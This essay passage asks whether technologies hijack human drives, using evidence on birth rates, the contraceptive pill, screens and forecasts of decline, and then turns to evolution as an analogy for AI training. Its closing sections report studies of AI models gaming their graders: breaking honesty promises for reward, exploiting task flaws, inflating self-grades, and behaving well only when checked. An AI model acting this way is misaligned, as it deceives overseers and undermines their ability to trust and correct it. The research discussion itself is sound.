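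The gap between how many children people want and how many they have is easy to exaggerate. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans put the ideal family at about 2.7 children on average, far above the birth rate of 1.6 per woman. But people who describe an ideal family may not be describing their own plans. And when women postpone having children, the birth rate for a single year understates how many they will eventually have.

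A fall in births can also combine a drop in the number of children women want with a growing shortfall between the number they want and the number they have. Suppose one generation of women wants 2.3 children on average and has 2.0, and their daughters want 1.9 and have 1.5.

| | Mothers | Daughters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children wanted | 2.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Children born | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
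| Shortfall | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

In this example, four-fifths of the fall comes from people wanting fewer children. Even this part of the fall needn't reflect a change in values, because people adjust how many children they want to how many they think they can manage.

Surveys give different impressions of which change matters more. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14 countries for a 2025 report, and 39% of respondents said that money had kept or would keep them from having as many children as they wanted. Only 14% mentioned the lack of a suitable partner. But when the Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed childless Americans under 50 who were unlikely to have children, 57% said a major reason was that they just didn't want to. The Population Fund asked about obstacles, and Pew asked only people who didn't expect to become parents, so both results could be right.

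### Cost, partners, contraception and screens

If cost were the main obstacle to having children, people who suddenly became richer should have more of them. David Cesarini and colleagues (2023) tested this with Swedish lottery players. Men who won large sums became more likely to marry and had more children, but the researchers found no clear effect on how many children women had. Money may therefore help men have children mostly by making them more attractive as partners. If so, cost and difficulty finding a partner are hard to treat as rival explanations for low birth rates.

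The lottery result also bears on a speculative theory. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that people evolved to judge their social rank by their absolute wealth. On this theory, as societies got rich, everyone came to feel like nobility and put off having children to invest in education, art or careers, as an ambitious young noble might. A drive would then be misfiring, much as drives did in Tinbergen's birds. But the essay offers no birth data, and the theory seems to predict that lottery winners will have fewer children. Hanson could reply that people judge their rank by their wealth over many years, so a sudden win wouldn't count for much.

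Contraception makes it easier for people to have only as many children as they want, but it doesn't explain why they want few. Birth rates began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century and in America in the nineteenth, long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960.

The best evidence that entertainment can lower births concerns the families people see on screen. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) studied the spread of the Globo television network across Brazil. In its soap operas, most of the leading female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the others had one. When an area began to receive Globo, women there became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. They may have come to want smaller families, or learned that smaller families were acceptable. Entertainment could also lower births by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with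 a partner or looking for one, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Studies disagree about whether the internet raises or lowers birth rates. Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst (2017) attributed at least 7% of the fall in American teenage births from 1999 to 2007 to the spread of broadband. In Germany, Francesco Billari and colleagues (2019) found that broadband raised births among highly educated women, perhaps because they could work from home. South Korea's birth rate fell below replacement in the 1980s, before smartphones, so feeds and streaming can't have started the decline, though they may well contribute to it now.

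Melissa Kearney and colleagues (2022) found no economic or policy change that explained much of the fall in American births since 2007. They suggest that births fell because younger adults have different priorities, which is plausible but rests partly on the failure of other explanations.

Whatever the cause, parents haven't become less devoted to the children they have. Using time diaries from 11 Western countries, Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas (2016) found that mothers' average daily childcare time rose from 54 minutes in 1965 to 104 minutes in 2012, while fathers' rose from 16 minutes to 59. If pets and screens had captured the drive to care for infants, we would expect parents to give their children less care. Taiwan's pet registry also showed no sign that dogs generally prevent births.

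### Customs that keep coming back

In 1971 the anthropologist Robin Fox imagined people with no inherited culture settling on an island. He predicted that within a few generations of acquiring a language, their descendants would have marriage, taboos, dancing, initiation rites and ways of settling disputes. Nobody can run this experiment, but anthropologists find such practices almost everywhere, in both hunter-gatherer groups and industrial cities. Utopian communities have abolished marriage, but only briefly.

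A likely reason is that people everywhere want many of the same things and keep whatever seems to help. Parents want a crying baby to sleep, so they invent lullabies. This process favours whatever appears to work, which is why people also keep consulting diviners who can't see the future. The same trial and error could produce a snack or a social media feed that exploits human drives. Recurring customs are therefore good evidence that these drives are stable, but not that the drives are hard to exploit.

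Some moral judgments recur just as reliably. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. They found 962 passages recording a moral judgment of such behaviour, and in 961 the judgment was positive. These societies could still differ greatly in whom they counted as members of the group, or in how they resolved conflicts between loyalty to a brother and fairness to a stranger.

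Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values related to tolerance and self-expression diverged most between countries, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world. If modern technology pushed everyone's values in one direction, we would expect countries' values to become more alike as they adopted it.

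### How the pill changed sexual morals

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, 2023) explains how a technology can alter morals without acting on anyone's brain. A technology can give people new options or make existing ones easier or harder to choose. It can also create new relationships, shift burdens and power within existing ones, and change how people see a situation.

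The contraceptive pill fits several of these mechanisms. It gave women a reliable method that they controlled, so sex before marriage carried much less risk of pregnancy. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) compared American states, which began letting young unmarried women get the pill at different times. In states that allowed it earlier, women married later and more of them trained for professions such as law and medicine. As more women used the pill and married later, a rule against sex before marriage did less to protect them from pregnancy and required them to abstain for longer.

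Attitudes changed accordingly, though slowly. Jean Twenge and colleagues (2015) found that 29% of Americans saw nothing wrong with sex before marriage in the early 1970s, compared with 58% around 2011. Over the same period, the share who saw nothing wrong with extramarital sex fell from 4% to 1%. People seem to have dropped the rule against premarital sex, whose main purpose had weakened, but kept the rule against affairs, which protects trust between spouses. If the pill had simply loosened sexual restraint, acceptance of affairs should have risen too, since the pill also makes them less risky.

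The wider acceptance of sex before marriage looks more like growth than hijacking, because most people who accept it could learn how the pill changed attitudes and still accept it. Religious critics would answer that the rule against it was never only about pregnancy, and that a society that has lost a value would have trouble noticing the loss.

### What totals leave out

National figures can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30% of older people and 70% of younger people approve of something, the two groups are the same size, and everyone keeps the same view for life. If later generations approve at the same rate as the young, overall approval rises from 50% to 70% as the older generation dies. Researchers can distinguish this from persuasion only by surveying the same people more than once.

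Population totals also don't show whose behavior changed. A country's drinking can fall by a tenth because everyone drinks slightly less or because a few alcoholics stop, and only the second would be a recovery from anything like hijacking.

Technologies also spread alongside other changes, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The pill spread at the same time as television, higher education for women and easier divorce, and smartphones spread during a recession and a rise in house prices. Goldin and Katz could partly separate the pill's effects from the rest because access to it varied with state law. Few countries have introduced smartphones in some regions but not others, so similar comparisons are rarely possible for smartphones.

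Hijacking is also harder to test for when values change over several generations, because the test requires people who remember their values from before the technology. Hardly anyone now under 60 in a rich country knew adult life before the pill, so before long nobody will be able to compare their own sexual morals from before and after it.

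## Predictions drawn from the human case

Some writers expect human values to give way as artificial rewards improve. Others, drawing on much the same evidence, think these values have held up surprisingly well and forecast the opposite. Both sides have also used the human case to predict what trained AI systems will do.

### Forecasts of decline

In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that markets will keep making products more tempting, even after the products start to harm their buyers. The argument has three premises:

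1. People tend to choose the more tempting of two products.
2. A company therefore gains by making its product slightly more tempting than its rivals'. In Yudkowsky's example, a game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers.
3. People's self-control evolved to deal with the temptations of hunter-gatherer life, and may not cope with stronger ones.

One reader argued that companies may not stop before they ruin their paying customers, because what is bad for an industry can still be good for a single company. Suppose two games share 1,000 players equally, and each game ruins 10% of its players every year. After a year, each company has 450 players left. If one company makes its game more tempting, wins all 1,000 players and ruins 15% of them every year, it has 850 left after the first year. Even with no new players, for about 12 years it has more players than it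 would have had by sharing.

The third premise is weaker. Yudkowsky described willpower as a supply that runs down with use, as many psychologists then did. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories repeat a standard experiment on this, and the effect was close to zero. People can also avoid a temptation instead of resisting it. Another reader had never tried *World of Warcraft* because they found some games unusually addictive. Avoidance works only for people who foresee their own weakness, but participants in *Digital Addiction* predicted their own use fairly well.

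In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Miller (2006) extends the forecast to other planets. The paradox is that intelligent life ought to be common in our galaxy, yet we have found no sign of it. Miller suggests that intelligent species become absorbed in entertainment and gradually die out. Technology supplies the cues of reproductive success, such as tasty food and attractive mates, without the success, and Miller thinks it improves much faster than people's ability to resist it.

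Miller's evidence is thin. For example, Miller says that people read more novels and had fewer children after the invention of the printing press, but French birth rates began to fall more than three centuries after Gutenberg. Miller also expects people with more inherited self-control to outbreed the rest. If that happened on other planets too, their inhabitants should eventually have recovered and explored the galaxy. Miller allows that this may have happened on a few planets, but doesn't explain why only a few.

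Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, think artificial pleasure could weaken a society through overdoses, self-neglect and low birth rates, and so contribute to its collapse. They don't expect it to wipe people out by itself. Societies have survived earlier addictions because these either spread slowly or affected few people. A catastrophic "super-drug" would have to be easy to get, simple to use and apparently harmless at first. Users would keep raising the dose and recruiting their friends, and the damage would appear late.

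Some of these features already exist separately. In the "choking game", teenagers cut off their own air supply for a brief high. It requires only knowledge, and it killed at least 82 people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. In 2015, biologists engineered yeast that makes an opioid, which raises the possibility of brewing such drugs at home.

Turchin and Denkenberger also give reasons to doubt their own forecast. Most people who could get opiates don't want them. A wide choice of pleasures offers some protection, because most people prefer a varied life to pressing one button. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that pets lower birth rates by satisfying the desire for children, but Taiwan's pet registry has since shown no sign of this.

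### Can resistance keep up?

All three forecasts depend on artificial rewards improving faster than people's resistance to them. Rapid improvement is plausible for feeds, games and chatbots, because companies can test many versions on their users. It's less clear for direct brain stimulation. Seventy years after Olds's experiments on rats, electrodes still require surgery, and most seem to produce more wanting than pleasure.

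Resistance has improved too. Evolution changes it very little in a few generations, but people also resist through laws, customs, medicines and software. Cigarettes have many of the features on Turchin and Denkenberger's list, since they are simple to use, smokers offer them to friends and the harm takes decades to appear. Yet the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by about three-quarters since 1965.

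This history doesn't show that resistance will always come soon enough, and speed is Turchin and Denkenberger's main worry. We can put it as simple arithmetic:

temptations not yet under control = new temptations per year × years needed to control each one

Suppose a society takes 40 years to get a strong new temptation under control. If one appears every 40 years, the society has an average of one uncontrolled temptation at a time. If one appears every five years, it has eight. To get back to one, it would have to learn to control each in five years.

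Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Turchin and Denkenberger say that methods of stimulating the brain's reward system are multiplying exponentially, but give no count. They thought an explosion of such technologies could come within 10 to 30 years of 2018.

Some temptations might never provoke resistance. People turned against cigarettes partly because most smokers wished they could quit. If a product changed what its users endorsed, they would have no reason to buy a blocking app or vote for a tax. None of the three forecasts establishes that such a product is likely, but it would do far more than a slightly more addictive game to make them come true.

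### The drive for status

The case for optimism starts from the fact that people use condoms, even though natural selection favoured those who passed on their genes. In AI safety, *alignment* means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Many writers say, loosely, that evolution failed to align people with the goal of spreading their genes.

Eli Tyre argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that the desire for status is an exception. The signs of status vary widely between cultures, from money to military success, but people learn to recognise them anywhere. They also pursue status for decades, in careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved.

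The post attracted many objections, and Tyre later called it badly written and restated a narrower claim about whether evolution can make people want something abstract. On one common view, evolution can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes, and these desires misfire when circumstances change. Heterosexual men's attraction to women fits that view, because learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive. The desire for status doesn't seem to fit, since people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

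Tyre had already raised one of the best objections in a footnote: we may be fitting the definition of "status" to whatever people turned out to pursue. One commenter noted that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, but said that learning this hadn't made them want to be groomed. Biologists can measure reproductive success by counting descendants, but another commenter pointed out that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

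Byrnes thinks the inborn part is simpler than a desire for status. In his account, people find it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them, and they acquire more specific desires through ordinary learning. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream at dinner of being a film star, without having any idea that links the two.

If Byrnes is right, the flexibility that has helped the drive to be admired persist also makes it easy to exploit. Someone who can enjoy admiration from strangers on a forum can probably enjoy it from a chatbot too, and Byrnes mentions flattering digital friends as a possible future addiction. Tyre's argument shows that people still want to be admired, but it doesn't show that they will insist on real admirers.

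Researchers could test whether people want real admirers or only a high follower count by telling people with large online followings that most of their followers are fake. Those who stopped caring about the number would have wanted real admirers. In Lindström and colleagues' experiment, people posted faster for likes that the researchers had invented, but the participants didn't know the likes were fake.

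### Scores for evolved goals

The blogger dynomight scores seven goals that psychologists have linked to reproduction in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. A goal gets 0 if modern people ignore it and 10 if they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did. The scores are subjective, and dynomight admits to making them up.

| Goal | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water and warmth | 9.5 | People avoid starving, but many eat badly |
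| Safety | 9 | People avoid violence, but could do more to avoid car crashes |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends with moderate effort |
| Status | 10 | People seem as interested as ever |
| Finding a partner | 8 | There are now substitutes and many competing activities |
| Keeping a partner | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but ancestral rates are unknown |
| Raising children | 7 | Births are falling, but some people go through years of fertility treatment |

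The average is 8.2, which dynomight finds remarkably high. But an average lets a strong interest in food make up for a weak interest in children. If people had to succeed at every goal to leave descendants, it would make more sense to multiply the scores, as fractions of 10:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.23

Multiplying the same invented numbers instead of averaging them gives a dismal result. Multiplying is too harsh, since people can have children without having many friends, but the difference shows that much of the optimism comes from averaging.

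The essay's reasoning is more useful than its numbers. To avoid choosing goals to fit what people already do, dynomight counts only lasting goals that mattered for reproduction in the ancestral environment. Under this rule, we can't say that people are well aligned with watching short videos just because they watch a lot of them.

The essay also separates two questions that writers often treat as one. The first is whether people still pursue the old goals, and dynomight thinks they mostly do. The second is whether pursuing those goals still spreads their genes, which it does much less reliably. A Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 biological children, but hardly anyone wants to copy him. The first question matters more for judging whether human values have been hijacked, because few people ever valued the number of their descendants for its own sake.

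### Do people refuse substitutes for friends and children?

A reader of dynomight's essay proposed that people accept substitutes for food or sex but not for the relationships that matter most to them. Most people would happily eat a sweet with no calories, and contraception is widely accepted. But a pill that gave someone the joys of parenthood without a child would strike many people as deeply wrong. The reader suspects that humans have evolved a general aversion to fooling themselves about such relationships.

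Dynomight's essay contains a counterexample. It gives friendship the lowest score and partly blames substitutes such as television. AI companions and dogs in strollers are also substitutes.

Even where people do refuse a substitute for a child, they may do so only because it is a poor copy. Some artificial sweeteners taste much like sugar, but nobody has made anything much like a child, so the comparison may be unfair. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks that technology can't yet exploit our social drives very effectively, and that puppies and social media do so only a little. He became more worried when Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, claimed to be serving 20,000 queries a second. He expects later AI companions to have much better language models, along with expressive faces and voices.

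If people have a real aversion to artificial friends, use of companions should level off even as the companions improve, but if people have only been rejecting bad copies, use should keep rising.

Our choice of examples may also be biased. Once people accept a substitute, they often stop calling it one. Many owners describe a dog as part of the family, and few people would call an adopted child a substitute for a genetic one. If we stop counting something as a substitute once people accept it, no example can disprove the rule that people refuse substitutes.

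The choice also depends on who is making it. In Weijers's survey, far fewer people refused the experience machine when they would lose their family and friends either way. Answers from people who already have close relationships may therefore overstate human resistance.

There is still good reason to expect some resistance, because love is usually for a particular individual. A parent won't swap their child for a more charming one the way a hungry person will swap a sandwich for a better one. This loyalty protects existing relationships, but someone deciding whether to have a child or make a friend has nobody yet to be loyal to. That would fit the population records, in which people have fewer children than they used to but parents spend more time with them.

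### Evolution as a model of AI training

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares have used the story of evolution and condoms as a warning about AI. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Once the system is capable enough to create new options for itself, those goals may lead to very different results. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

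Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution is a poor model of training. Evolution shaped minds only indirectly, by slowly changing the genes that build brains, and each brain then learned for itself. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one small step. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the system itself at every step of training.

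Pope also argues that modern people are new learners who grew up with ice cream and condoms, not ancient people who have moved to a new environment. Their behaviour therefore can't show what happens when a mind that has finished training meets something new.

Another critic compares training with breeding, because breeders, like AI developers, choose what to reward. Breeders have produced many kinds of dog that rarely attack people, but also pugs that struggle to breathe, so choosing what to select for doesn't guarantee a good result.

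Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, but thinks a better one still supports some of the warning. He imagines a designer who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago, left them alone, and has just come back. She finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and satisfying their curiosity with video games when she meant it to make them explore the landscape. The results surprise her even though she chose every drive herself. An AI developer who chooses a system's rewards could be surprised in the same way.

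Unlike the designer, who had to leave for 100,000 years, developers can check on a system as it learns and correct it. Byrnes doubts that they can keep up with a system that constantly comes up with new ideas, whereas optimists think they can. This disagreement is largely about supervision, and human history provides little evidence about that.

### AI models that game their rewards

Experiments on AI models are better evidence than either analogy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what they believe will be rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that seeks only a high score will behave the same way, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would behave differently.

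Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training for ability.

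| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The gap is more informative than the separate percentages, because reading so much about honesty may have made both copies more honest. These snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they suggest that training for ability can itself teach a model to seek reward.

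*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this by comparing two related models from the company DeepSeek. The one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, exploited flaws in its tasks substantially more often. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models scored well on visible goals but worse on hidden safety goals, even without training on those tasks. The paper attributes this gap to imperfect proxies rather than to particular training choices, much as John and colleagues' theory of proxy failure predicts.

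These models were pursuing a score rather than rewriting it, so none of this is quite wireheading. Africa and Ting's experiment, in which models set their own reward by grading themselves, comes closer. On the summarising task, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 when they had no effect on the reward, so more than half of the inflation may have been ordinary overconfidence. One model also kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, which shows that a system can game its reward and still do much of its job.

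These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim that learners need not pursue reward, since some trained models evidently act on beliefs about reward. Højmark and colleagues' test can't show whether such a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A person can decide never to try cocaine, and their learned desires give them little reason to try it. A model in training has much less of this protection, because training makes it try many different responses and strengthens those that score well. If one of Africa and Ting's models happened to give itself an unusually high grade, the reward made it more likely to do so again.

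People also vary in how susceptible they are, and most who try cocaine never become dependent. But a company may run millions of copies of one model, and they will all share any flaw its training produced.

Developers can change a model's rewards and retrain it, which nobody can do with human hunger. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work as intended, because a model that seeks reward might learn only that the grader now rewards different behavior, and behave well as long as it expects the grader to check.

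The human case shows that a learner's goals can differ from what its rewards were meant to encourage, but we can't infer from it how often this will happen in AI systems or how hard it will be to correct.

### What would change the forecasts

Cheap, safe stimulation would make the forecasts of decline more credible. Turchin and Denkenberger put the cost of implanting electrodes at $30,000 to $50,000, with about a 3% risk of bleeding in the brain. A headset that produced intense pleasure without surgery would remove both obstacles, and many people would try it out of curiosity. If most of them used it for an hour in the evening and kept seeing their friends, the forecasts would look much too gloomy. The forecasts would look about right if most gave up their friends and, after a year without the headset, still thought they had been right to do so.

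Artificial companions that people find better than friends would be a harder test of human values than anything so far. We wouldn't learn much from lonely people using them, because many have no good alternative. It would be more worrying if people with close friends gradually stopped seeing those friends and didn't miss them.

Selection for resistance would lead to the opposite prediction. Miller expects religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism to eventually outnumber everyone else, because they avoid the entertainment that distracts other people from having children. Whether they do depends on how many of their children stay resistant. Suppose 5% of people resist artificial rewards and have 2.4 children per woman, while everyone else has 1.5 and none of them become resistant.

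| Share of resisters' children who stay resistant | Resisters after 3 generations | After 6 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 47% |
| 80% | 9% | 16% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |

With these birth rates, resisters become more common only if more than about 63% of their children also become resisters. Parents can pass on resistance through genes or upbringing, but upbringing competes with what the child sees on a phone. Six generations take about 180 years, so even in the top row selection would come too late to help anyone now alive.
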